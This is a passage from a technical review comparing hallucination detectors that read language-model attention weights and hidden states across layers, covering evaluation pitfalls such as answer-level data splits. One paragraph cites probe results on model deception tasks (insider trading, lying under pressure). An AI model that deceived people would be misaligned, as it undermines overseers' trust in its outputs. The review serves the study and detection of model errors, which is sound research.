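| Windows | Summaries | Answers | 58.8% | 66.0% |

On marked passages, the two are about equally good. On windows, the residual-state probe appears far better, but it drops almost to chance when the task changes. The data split probably explains part of this. Frasca and colleagues, whose detector is described next, point out that the split could put passages from the same response in both the training and test data. Neighboring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so a probe with 4,096 inputs could score well by recognizing text from its training data.

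Chuang and colleagues also used the detectors to steer the model's writing. The model generated eight versions of the next eight tokens, and they used a detector to choose one. On XSum, a set of news articles not used in training, choosing with Lookback Lens raised the share of accurate summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing with the layer-28 probe left the share almost unchanged, at 48.9%.

Using all layers seems to help. When trained on answers and tested on summaries, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 85.3% with all layers and 81.2% with its best group of four layers, 13 to 16. When trained on summaries and tested on answers, it had 82.0% and 78.2%. The 100 most heavily weighted heads from the whole network also beat the 128 heads in layers 13 to 16, by 1.6 and 2.9 points, so the gain doesn't come only from having more inputs.

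This is some of the best evidence for reading many layers, but it concerns attention weights, which later layers don't carry forward as they do residual states. Joining residual states from several layers barely helped in the same study. On windows from the other task, joining layers 20, 24, 28 and 32 gave 58.8% and 59.2%, compared with 58.3% and 59.5% for the best single layers. Averaging all 32 layers was no better. However, all these scores are so close to guessing that the test could easily miss a real difference.

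### Message passing on attention graphs

A lookback ratio shows how a head divides its attention between the context and the model's own text, but not which tokens it attends to. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) introduced CHARM, a detector that keeps this information. CHARM represents the text as a graph with a node for each token. It links token i to an earlier token j if any head gives j a weight above 0.05, and each link carries the weights from every head in every layer. Each node starts with the weights that its token gives itself, and can also include the token's residual state.

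CHARM then updates the vector v(i) for each token using the tokens it attends to:

new v(i) = up[v(i), average over j of msg(v(j), α(i, j), p(i, j))]

Here α(i, j) contains the attention weights on the link, p(i, j) marks whether j belongs to the prompt or the response, and msg and up are small neural networks. After one to three rounds, another network turns the vectors into a score for each token or for the whole answer. Frasca and colleagues prove that a single round can approximate the lookback ratios as closely as desired, so CHARM can in principle learn everything Lookback Lens uses.

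They tested it on Chuang and colleagues' data, this time without splitting any response across the training, validation and test sets. They also used three tasks that depend less on a supplied text: naming actors in films, resolving pronouns in sentences that can elicit gender stereotypes (WinoBias), and solving mathematics problems. The table shows AUROC for single tokens in the first two columns and for whole answers in the others. The residual-state probe shown is the best of those trained on layers 24, 28 and 32.

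| Detector | Natural Questions | News summaries | Movies | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-state probe | 73.0% | 71.3% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Lookback Lens, tuned | 71.9% | 74.4% | – | – | – |
| CHARM, attention weights | 74.8% | 75.4% | 80.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| CHARM, weights and layer-24 residual state | 72.2% | 70.9% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

With attention weights alone, CHARM beats the residual-state probe by 2 and 4 points on the two tasks with a supplied text. Adding the residual state makes CHARM worse on both of these tasks, but raises its AUROC by 7 points on WinoBias and 4 on mathematics. Frasca and colleagues suspect that when a text is supplied, the attention weights already hold most of the useful signal, and the residual states mainly lead the detector to learn accidental patterns. As in InternalInspector's ablation, the change in score from adding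 an input may be weak evidence of what information that input contains.

Removing the links and processing each token separately lowered AUROC from 75.4% to 70.8% on news summaries, but only from 81.7% to 80.6% on mathematics, where the classifier used the residual state of layer 32. This fits the idea that errors about a supplied text depend on which parts of it the model attended to.

Using residual states from more layers helped slightly. On mathematics, CHARM reached 82.7% with layers 24, 28 and 32 together, one percentage point more than with layer 32 alone.

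A detector that uses the position of each attention head does poorly on language models it wasn't trained on. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. On the same hallucinated token, the ratios at matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. On models left out of training, CHARM had an average AUROC of 48% and residual-state probes had 51%. LEMON, which ignores the numbering of heads and also uses the models' output probabilities, reached 69%.

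### Why errors about a supplied text favor attention

Only attention moves information between tokens, so a model that answers from a passage must use it to move information from the relevant words to the position where it is generating the answer. If no attention head does this, the answer must come from what the model learned in training or from a guess. The attention weights show whether the transfer took place.

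*ReDeEP* (2024) studies models that answer from retrieved documents. It identifies "copying heads", which take content from the documents, and feed-forward blocks that add knowledge from training. When the model knew the right answer, the copying heads made better use of the documents than in hallucinations, and these feed-forward blocks added less. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), ReDeEP's detector measures both contributions in selected layers and combines them in a regression.

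*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) also reports that the heads that best separated supported from unsupported answers were often among the 25 strongest copying heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In hallucinated answers, these heads often attended strongly to the first token of the text, which copying heads are known to do when they have nothing to copy.

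The lookback ratio counts the first token as part of the context, so a head that attends to that token when it has nothing to copy can have a high ratio. Chuang and colleagues found that for some heads, a high ratio predicts an unsupported claim. They suggest that these heads keep the model consistent with what it has already written, but some may just be copying heads that had no match.

For factual recall, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) supports the other half of Beigi and colleagues' explanation. It finds a direction in the residual state that separates questions about made-up people and things from questions about real ones. Each layer adds a(l) and m(l) to the residual state, so the difference between the two groups along this direction splits exactly into attention and feed-forward parts. The feed-forward blocks contributed 42.3 units and the attention blocks 7.5.

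Attention still matters for factual recall. With the attention states removed from layers 17 to 25, the model still answered 95% of the questions about real things correctly, and it declined 75% of those about made-up things, up from 60%. With them removed from layer 13 onward, the two figures fell to 0% and 5%. The later feed-forward blocks evidently use information that attention has gathered in earlier layers.

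Attention weights can also reveal factual errors directly. Suresh and colleagues cite work showing that models attend less to the name of a person or thing they know little about. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) finds a few heads that give more weight to the preceding token when the answer is correct. Averaging over all heads largely hides the difference. In CHARM's results on film questions, which the model answered from memory, attention weights alone still beat the residual-state probes by 3 points.

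The evidence for attention states, as opposed to weights, is weaker. When CH-Wang and colleagues looked for claims that a supplied text didn't support, feed-forward probes did slightly better than attention probes. Chuang and colleagues found no clear difference between attention and residual states, although all their scores in that test were close to chance. InternalInspector's 11-point advantage for attention states on SQuAD therefore needs replication. ReDeEP's findings suggest that both attention and feed-forward blocks should help detect unsupported claims, because a model that neglects the supplied text tends to rely more on its feed-forward blocks.

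*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* offers only limited evidence against attention weights. On HaluEval's question-answering task, residual-state probes had an AUROC of at least 99.7%, compared with 87–94% for the entropy of the attention weights. But this entropy came from the first layer only, and it measures how widely attention is spread, not where it goes. Chuang and colleagues had also rejected HaluEval for their own experiments because GPT-3.5 wrote the hallucinated answers and humans wrote the correct ones. A probe can score well on such data by recognizing who wrote the answer.

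## All layers against the best single layer

When researchers keep everything else the same, using several layers instead of the best single layer raises AUROC by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on average. One study of wrong answers reports a clearly larger gain, but it uses a different metric and its single-layer scores are unstable. Using all layers may also help when there are tens of thousands of labeled answers, more than many correctness datasets contain.

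### What to keep the same

A fair comparison uses the same tokens, correctness labels, training answers and type of classifier for both detectors, and chooses the single layer on validation data. Any of these can matter more than the number of layers. In one experiment from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the average AUROC of a best-layer probe from 93.5% to 95.7%, and combining five layers then added only 0.3 points.

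The choice of layer can bias the comparison in either direction. If researchers report whichever layer did best on the test data, they overstate the single layer's accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measures this bias for probes that detect which characters a word contains. Reporting the best of twelve layers, instead of choosing the layer on held-out data, inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the task. This inflation is as large as many of the gains reported for full-depth detectors.

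Comparing against the last layer has the opposite effect. The table, again from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, shows average AUROC for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Every row except CLAP uses the same logistic regression on the last token's residual state. The rows with several layers average the predictions of separate probes.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
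| Last layer | 91.8% |
| Random layer | 91.8% |
| Layer a quarter of the way through | 91.0% |
| Middle layer | 94.1% |
| Best single layer | 95.2% |
| Best five layers | 95.4% |
| Best ten layers | 95.2% |
| All layers | 94.4% |
| CLAP, all layers | 92.8% |

The last layer does no better than a random one, so a new detector can gain more than 3 points over it just by reading a better layer. CLAP shows how misleading this baseline can be. It beats the last layer by 1 point, about as much as in its original paper, yet it loses to the best single layer by 2.4 points. (CLAP had somewhat less training data here, because its scores come from three-fold instead of five-fold cross-validation.)

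### Five layers against one, up to 70 billion parameters

LayerMix, the five-layer method in the table, ranks the layers by cross-validation within the training data, trains a separate probe on each of the top five, and averages their predictions. It beats the best single layer by 0.2 points on average, and the difference is statistically significant in six of nine combinations of model and dataset. The comparison slightly favors the single layer, which was chosen after the results were known. But a stricter form of cross-validation shifted the estimates by up to 1 point, five times LayerMix's average lead.

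The same paper gives scores for 25 models, which makes it the broadest test on large models. In the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, LayerMix beats the best single layer by 0.4 points on average. In the six with 13 to 70 billion, the average gain is 0.2 points, with no gain above 0.5. The larger models leave less room for improvement, since their best layers average 96.4%, compared with 91.8% for the small ones. In both groups, LayerMix closes about 5% of the remaining gap to 100%, so these results give no evidence that reading more layers becomes more valuable as models grow.

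The main weakness of this evidence is that the models read right and wrong responses supplied by the datasets instead of writing their own. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction that separated right from wrong supplied responses had an AUROC of only 47.7% on answers the model had written itself. The benefit of combining layers might therefore be larger or smaller for a model's own answers.

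### One layer against nine in LOTUS

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar control on answers that the models wrote themselves. LOTUS compresses layers 15 to 23 into 896 numbers per answer and uses a random forest to classify the answer from them. The control instead used principal component analysis to compress either the best single layer or the average of the nine layers to 896 numbers. They also varied the number of weighted layer mixtures that LOTUS keeps. They used the same random forest and question-level split throughout. The table shows AUROC averaged over five runs.

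| Input | Numbers per answer | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 896 | 88.05% | 86.54% | 89.11% | 83.12% |
| Average of nine layers | 896 | 87.87% | 86.97% | 88.28% | 80.92% |
| Nine layers, one mixture | 192 | 88.04% | 87.41% | 89.07% | 81.32% |
| Nine layers, five mixtures (LOTUS) | 896 | 87.76% | 87.82% | 89.22% | 82.47% |
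| Nine layers, nine mixtures | 1,664 | 87.61% | 87.52% | 88.95% | 81.87% |

LOTUS and the best single layer each score higher in two comparisons. LOTUS is 0.1 points ahead on average, which is less than the standard deviation of its scores between runs (0.9 to 2 points). Sharma and colleagues do not explain how they chose the best layer. If they chose it by test score, the single-layer results are a little too high.

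The best-layer version probably reads two neighboring layers rather than one. Its published parameter count matches that of a version that keeps all three of LOTUS's summaries, one of which measures the change from each layer to the next.

Comparing different numbers of mixtures supports the same conclusion. With one mixture, LOTUS reduces each summary of the nine layers to a single weighted sum, which discards most of the differences between layers. Using nine mixtures preserves all of those differences but raises the average score by only 0.03 points. The added information could have helped while the extra numbers made overfitting easier, but there is no sign that the random forest needs the layers' signals kept separate.

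### Where the band of layers starts

Moving the nine-layer band changes the results much more than shrinking it to one layer does. Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment with other bands, still using the random forest. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, so the last row applies only to Llama.

| Layers read | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA |
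|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–11 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 84.0% |
| 7–15 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 85.6% |
| 11–19 | 87.5% | 87.3% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| 15–23 (LOTUS) | 87.5% | 87.9% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| 19–27 | 85.8% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 79.8% |
| 23–31 | – | – | 87.8% | 79.5% |

LOTUS's band is the best in only one of the four columns. On Llama, starting the band at layer 7 instead of layer 15 would have gained 1.8 points on TruthfulQA and 3.2 on TyDiQA. This also complicates the best-layer control, because Llama may have a better layer earlier on if Sharma and colleagues searched only within their band. Nine early layers should be compared with the best single early layer, but they don't report that test.

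They also tested single layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but with a different classifier, logistic regression. For each layer, they summarized the activations over the answer's tokens, reduced them to 64 numbers and gave these to the classifier. They evaluated it by cross-validation, keeping all answers to a question in the same fold.

| Layer | TruthfulQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 82.3% | 77.3% |
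| 4 | 86.4% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| 12 | 86.8% | 85.9% |
| 17 | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| 22 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 27 (last) | 83.8% | 83.8% |

Layer 17 alone, with 64 numbers, scores slightly higher here than LOTUS does with 896 numbers from nine layers. The two tables are not directly comparable, because the classifier and the evaluation both differ. With a logistic regression instead of its random forest, LOTUS scores only 80.2% on TruthfulQA and 84.1% on TyDiQA. A linear classifier trained on a few hundred questions apparently does better with the numbers from one good layer than with those from nine.

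The probe in the embedding row reads an answer's embeddings before any layer has processed them, so it can use only the words in the answer. On TruthfulQA, it scores within 6 points of the best layer. Some words are evidently more common in wrong answers, and the residual state can carry this information through every later layer. Part of the information that the layers share may therefore be about which words the answer contains.

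### InternalInspector by depth

To test the effect of depth, Beigi and colleagues trained InternalInspector separately on shallow layers (0–4), middle layers (13–17) and deep layers (27–31). The middle layers generally had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, BoolQ and OpenBookQA, but using all 32 layers was more accurate still.

They take this as support for reading every layer. But the full input has more than six times as many numbers as any band, and 17 of the 32 layers belong to no band, so the improvement could come from a better layer that the bands left out. The encoder may also be a poor match for such short inputs, because ResNet18's standard first filters span seven layers and always extend past the edge of a five-layer band. The experiment has no single-layer version, so one middle layer with a simpler classifier might have done as well.

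### Evidence for a larger gain

The clearest contrary result comes from Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*. Their detector uses a small transformer to combine the residual states of an early, a middle and a late layer. During training, they add noise to the states and reword the questions, and they penalize the detector if its confidence rises as these changes get larger.

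On TriviaQA, using three layers instead of the best single layer raised AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 1.8 to 4.8 points in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. AUPRC is the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. It depends on how common right answers are, so the gains don't translate directly into AUROC.

Two details make the result less convincing. First, Luan and colleagues report that single-layer scores fluctuate strongly with depth, whereas Di Cicco and others found long plateaus. The fluctuations suggest that training was unstable. If so, a second or third layer could help by making training more reliable rather than by adding information. Second, Luan and colleagues' other ablations show some noise, since removing the two-stage training procedure, which is supposed to help, raised the score for Qwen3-4B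 by 1.1 points. Still, noise of this size would not explain a gain of 4.8 points, and unlike the LayerMix experiments, this one tests predictions of whether a model's own answers are correct. It deserves a replication with a simple linear probe.

### Why many good layers can add so little

A simple model shows why 32 informative layers may be hardly better than one. Suppose a separate probe on each layer gives every answer a score. Among answers with the same label, each probe's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Right answers score higher than wrong ones by d on average. The AUROC of one probe is then

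AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For d = 1.5, this is 85.6%.

Averaging n such probes leaves the gap between right and wrong answers at d, but some of the noise cancels out. How much depends on ρ, the correlation between the noise of any two probes. The variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n, so relative to the new standard deviation, the gap becomes

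d(n) = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If ρ is 1, all probes make the same errors and averaging changes nothing. If ρ is 0, the gap grows with the square root of n. The table shows the AUROC for d = 1.5.

| Noise correlation ρ | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.6 | 85.6% | 88.2% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| 0.3 | 85.6% | 90.6% | 94.5% | 96.9% |

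With a correlation of 0.9, going from one layer to 32 gains 1.2 points, and infinitely many layers would add almost nothing more. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain is over 11 points. Researchers could measure ρ directly by comparing the scores of probes at different depths, or estimate it from the results. LayerMix's increase from 95.2% to 95.4% with five layers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97, though this is a rough estimate because it assumes that the five layers are equally good. We would also expect high correlations from residual states, because each contains most of what earlier layers added.

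Real layers differ in quality, so a plain average can do worse than the best layer alone. Suppose one layer has d = 1.5, another has d = 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.9. Averaging the two lowers AUROC from 85.6%, the better layer's score, to 81.8%. This may be why averaging all layers did worse than the best single layer in the LayerMix experiments.

A trained combination can do better than an average by using the weaker layer to cancel noise. In the same example, the best weights are proportional to 0.6 for the stronger layer and −0.35 for the weaker one. Subtracting part of the weaker layer's score removes more noise than signal, and AUROC rises to 88.6%. So a second layer can be useful even when the two are highly correlated. But the detector has to estimate these weights from labeled answers, and small errors in them can wipe out the benefit.

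### More labels favor more layers

If the useful combinations are hard to learn, reading all layers should help more as the number of labels grows. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* provides some evidence for this from models with up to 72 billion parameters. It compares a linear probe that reads the last token in one layer with a larger probe that reads every token in every layer. The larger probe scores each token, smooths those scores, and uses the maximum as the score for the text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the larger probe has 100,352 weights and the smaller one has 3,584.

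On short true and false statements with Qwen2.5-32B, the all-layer probe overtook the single-layer probe at about 9,100 labels. Extrapolating from smaller models, the paper predicts that with a million labels the all-layer probe would reach an AUROC of 93.5% and the single-layer probe 92.3%, a difference of only 1.2 points. That difference includes the benefit of reading every token, so the part due to the extra layers could be smaller.

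The crossover point varies with the model and the task. Across 200 random combinations of model, task and number of labels, the all-layer probe was better than the single-layer probe, or within half a point of it, 61% of the time. A rule that used the single-layer probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above that did slightly better, at 68%. The smaller datasets in the LOTUS experiments have about 2,000 to 5,000 labeled training answers per model, so this rule would use the single-layer probe for them.

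### Avoiding the choice of layer

Supporters of full-depth detectors can reasonably reply that the best single layer is a demanding baseline, because someone has to find it and it changes between models and datasets, as it did in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. A detector that reads all layers doesn't depend on this choice. In the LayerMix experiments, averaging all layers scored 0.8 points below the best layer but 3.4 points above a layer a quarter of the way through the model. Using a fixed band of layers only partly solves the problem of choosing a layer, as LOTUS's losses on Llama show.

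However, the layer is easy to choose for a detector trained and used on the same kind of question, because the labels needed for training can also be used to select it. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* scored every layer by cross-validation in about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples. Selecting a layer next to the best one makes little difference, since scores near the peak are similar. Using the middle layer without any selection came within 0.3 points of averaging all layers.

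Choosing a single layer can still go wrong. *ForeSight* (2026) tries to predict early on whether Llama-3.1-8B will produce harmful text. The layer reported as the best single one had an F1 score of 59.9, lower than the last layer's 60.9, so however it was selected, it was not the best layer on the test. ForeSight combines signals from several layers and reached 73.1. But it also selects individual features, which on Mistral-7B raised F1 to 86.7, from 80.0 with the full states. The extra layers may therefore explain only part of its lead.

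The largest reported gains are on deception tasks. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* covers twelve models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters and finds that the best layer varies between models and tasks. Combining probes from several layers improved AUROC by 29% on a task about insider trading and by 78% on one about lying under pressure to cause harm. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, a 78% improvement means that the single-layer probe scored at most 56%, close to guessing. This supports combining layers to guard against a probe that fails completely, but it is weaker evidence that combining them improves on a layer that already works well.

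## Tests on new questions and new tasks

Most of the tests so far took their questions from the same dataset as the training questions. In real use, a detector has to judge answers to questions from other sources, where reading all layers gives only a small advantage that varies with the language model. InternalInspector loses about 22 points of accuracy on a new type of task. CLAP beats the best single layer on four of five models, but only by 1–4%. Some scores on familiar data are too high because a detector can learn to recognize the question instead of judging the answer.

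### InternalInspector on other datasets

Beigi and colleagues ran three tests of InternalInspector on Llama-2-7B, with test questions increasingly different from the training questions. In the first test, training and test questions came from the same dataset. In the second, they came from two datasets of the same type, such as CommonsenseQA and BoolQ for commonsense reasoning. In the third, the detector trained on four datasets of the other two types, so when tested on BoolQ it had seen only factual and reading comprehension questions. SciQA, a set of science questions, replaced TriviaQA here because its subjects are closer to those of MMLU. The table shows accuracy.

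| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset of the same type | Trained on other types of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQA | 83.6% | 73.7% | 61.9% |
| MMLU | 81.5% | 70.7% | 59.8% |
| BoolQ | 81.2% | 69.4% | 59.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3% | 67.3% | 58.5% |
| SQuAD | 80.7% | 68.3% | 59.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 79.1% | 69.8% | 53.9% |

Average accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and then to 59%. A lack of training data probably didn't cause the last drop, since the detector trained on four datasets instead of one.

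Beigi and colleagues stress that InternalInspector beats baselines trained on the test dataset even when it is trained on a different dataset of the same type. They also call its results on new types of task comparable to those of the baselines. On these new types, it is on average 1.8 points behind SAPLMA across the five datasets with a SAPLMA score. But the baselines are weak. Reversing the verdicts of one of them, self-evaluation, would give higher accuracy on all five datasets than InternalInspector reaches on new types of task.

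Part of the drop may come from the 0.5 threshold. If the language model gets 70% of the training questions right but only 40% of the test questions, a detector may still rank the answers well but score too many of them above 0.5. Without AUROC scores, we can't tell how much of the drop this explains.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the larger drop to differences in the model's internal states between types of task. Their ablation fits this explanation, since feed-forward states gave the best results on factual questions and attention states on reading comprehension. A detector trained on factual questions would learn to rely on feed-forward states, which would be less useful than attention states on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. If so, a wide input gives the detector more ways to learn patterns that don't carry over to new tasks. We can't tell how large this effect is, because Beigi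 and colleagues did not run the same test on a single-layer probe.

### CLAP over twenty transfers

Suresh and colleagues included single-layer probes. They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of facts from the database Wikidata, which cover the countries that cities are in, players' dates of birth, and film casts. Training on each of the five datasets and testing on each of the other four gives twenty pairs.

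For comparison, they trained a linear probe on every layer and used these probes in four ways: the last layer's probe, the probe most accurate on validation data from the training dataset, the probe most confident about each answer, and a majority vote. The table shows how much higher CLAP's AUROC was, averaged over the twenty pairs. The gains are apparently relative, so a 2% gain on an AUROC of 65% would be 1.3 points.

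| Model | Over the last layer | Over the most accurate layer | Over the most confident layer | Over the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 4.9% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.1% | 1.3% | −1.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.4% | −1.6% | −2.2% | 5.9% |

Only the first two columns of gains compare using all layers with using one, because the confidence rule and the vote both need a probe on every layer. CLAP's average lead over the last layer is 3.9%, compared with 0.1 to 1.6 points on familiar data. Its average lead over the most accurate layer is 1.4%, but on Llama-3.1, the most recent of the five models, CLAP trails that layer by 1.6%. So changing the dataset hurts a last-layer probe more than it hurts CLAP, but choosing a better layer recovers most of the difference. The paper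 gives no error bars for these averages, and the twenty pairs reuse the same five datasets, so a gap of 1% or 2% could easily be noise.

The percentages also don't show how badly some transfers went. The next table gives AUROC on the city facts for Llama-7B and includes the simpler all-layer detectors that Suresh and colleagues tested as alternatives to CLAP.

| Detector | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on Natural Questions |
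|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling over all layers | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Concatenation, 256 numbers per layer | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| Concatenation, 4,096 numbers per layer | 57.5% | 53.9% |
| CLAP, one transformer layer | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| CLAP, two transformer layers | 57.4% | 55.8% |

On TriviaQA itself, the larger CLAP reaches 82.0%. On city facts, it and all the other methods are barely better than guessing. Suresh and colleagues conclude from this table that attention across layers helps on unfamiliar data, with significant gains over concatenation. The gains over the concatenation classifier of similar size are 0.6 and 1.4 points, while CLAP's own scores have standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.6 points between runs. I would not call these gains significant, and they would not pass most statistical tests.

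The results for Gemma-2B are very different. After training on TriviaQA, CLAP scored 76.3% on TriviaQA and 79.0% on city facts. Of the two all-layer detectors, only CLAP did better than the best probe at a single depth, which scored 72.3%. The other, an ensemble of such probes from all depths, built like the one by CH-Wang and colleagues, scored 66.4%. The standard deviations are 4 to 5 points, and CLAP reads one token, while the other two methods read twenty.

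Results for other detectors are a little more encouraging. BEATRICE's additional signals helped slightly more on new datasets than on familiar ones, and LLM Factoscope mostly kept its lead over SAPLMA on new types of fact. But both detectors differ from their baselines in more than the number of layers.

Training on more varied data doesn't reliably help. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that ACT-ViT improved when it learned from several models and datasets at once. But when Sharma and colleagues reran ACT-ViT with new test questions, the jointly trained version scored 2.2 to 5.1 points below the ordinary one on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA.

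### How a detector can learn the question

If a language model answers geography questions well and questions about film casts badly, a detector that has only learned to tell the two topics apart will score well on a mixture of both, although it doesn't detect whether any given answer is right. The same detector will classify nearly all answers to obscure geography questions as right, even if many are wrong.

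In its main experiments, InternalInspector reads only the end of the prompt, so it can only recognize hard questions. This helps someone who asks a question once and wants to know whether to trust the reply. It doesn't help in choosing between several answers to the same question, and the link between topic and difficulty may not hold in another dataset.

Sharma and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 that report shortcuts of this kind: *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, by Dubanowska and colleagues, and *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, by Seo, Lee and Yeo.

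The shortcut gets much easier if the test questions also appear in the training data. This can happen when researchers sample several answers per question and then divide the answers at random. With ten answers per question and 75% of answers going to training, a question stays on one side only if all ten of its answers land there. The chance that it appears on both sides is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ = 94.4%

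In Sharma and colleagues' data, the actual share was 93–96%. The test answers are new to the detector, but it was trained on other labeled answers to nearly all of the same questions. A question-level split would give training and test sets of almost the same sizes, so readers can't spot the problem from the reported totals. HARP's released code splits the data by answer, and ACT-ViT's code does something similar.

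Sharma and colleagues ran three detectors under both splits with the same answers and labels. The table shows how many AUROC points each detector gained from the answer-level split.

| Model | Detector | Layers read | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARP | Last | 13.3 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LOTUS | 15–23 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
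| Qwen2.5-7B | ACT-ViT | All | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARP | Last | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LOTUS | 15–23 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ACT-ViT | All | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

The average gain is 8.0 points for HARP, 6.4 for LOTUS and 3.0 for ACT-ViT. ACT-ViT gained the least, even though it reads every layer and the widest input might offer the most opportunity to memorize questions. The classifier probably matters more than the input here. LOTUS uses a random forest, which can easily memorize its training examples. ACT-ViT's training randomly switches off 30% of its units to prevent memorization.

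The answer-level split raises some detectors' scores more than others', so it can change their ranking. LOTUS beats ACT-ViT by an average of 1.1 points with a question-level split, where the test questions are new, and by 4.6 points with an answer-level split. HARP reads only the last layer, while ACT-ViT reads all of them. On TyDiQA, HARP scores lower than ACT-ViT for both models with the question-level split, but higher for both with the answer-level split.

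All these effects are larger than the 0.1 to 0.3 points that using several layers gained over the best single layer in controlled comparisons. A gain that small therefore has to be measured on data split by question.

### Comparing answers to the same question

A question-level split stops a detector from memorizing test questions, but not from recognizing hard ones. The test sets of Sharma and colleagues even reward this skill, because they include all answers to questions that the language model never got right. Within-question AUROC removes the reward. It uses only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and compares each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question:

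within-question AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten tries and a hard question correctly in one of ten. A detector gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard question a score of 0.1. Ordinary AUROC, which pools the answers to both questions, is 90%. Within-question AUROC is 50%, because the right and wrong answers to each question have the same score.

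Questions with an even mix of right and wrong answers count most because they supply the most pairs. A question with five right and five wrong answers supplies 25 pairs, while one with nine right answers and one wrong answer supplies nine.

The table shows the pooled AUROC first and the within-question AUROC second, both with a question-level split.

| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA |
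|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 77.5% / 67.8% | 79.9% / 82.7% | 79.6% / 67.8% | 75.0% / 75.9% |
| ACT-ViT | 85.4% / 78.5% | 82.8% / 81.9% | 89.1% / 83.5% | 79.4% / 80.5% |
| LOTUS | 87.8% / 82.1% | 87.9% / 88.1% | 89.2% / 82.7% | 82.5% / 81.3% |

All three detectors can tell right from wrong answers to the same question, so they have learned more than how difficult a question is. On TruthfulQA, HARP's score drops by 10 to 12 points when only answers to the same question are compared, and the other two detectors' scores drop by about 6 or 7. On TyDiQA, the scores with and without comparisons across questions are nearly equal, perhaps because the supplied passages make the questions more equal in difficulty.

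HARP's larger loss may be due to the weakness of the last layer, which also did poorly in the single-layer surveys, rather than to a benefit from reading more layers. The proper comparison would be between LOTUS and its own best-layer control, but Sharma and colleagues compared those two only on pooled AUROC.

The scores are also less precise than pooled ones. For Qwen on TyDiQA, each run has about 1,000 pairs from at most 110 questions. HARP's score on TruthfulQA with Llama has a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. Small changes to a detector can also affect the scores. Letting ACT-ViT read up to 100 tokens instead of 20 raised its within-question score for Qwen on TyDiQA from 81.9% to 85.3%, which closes more than half of its gap to LOTUS.

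Within-question performance holds up fairly well when a detector is transferred to another language model. When Sharma and colleagues transferred LOTUS between Qwen and Llama without correctness labels from the new model, its within-question AUROC was 2 to 4 points below that of a detector trained directly on the new model.

### Answers that give themselves away

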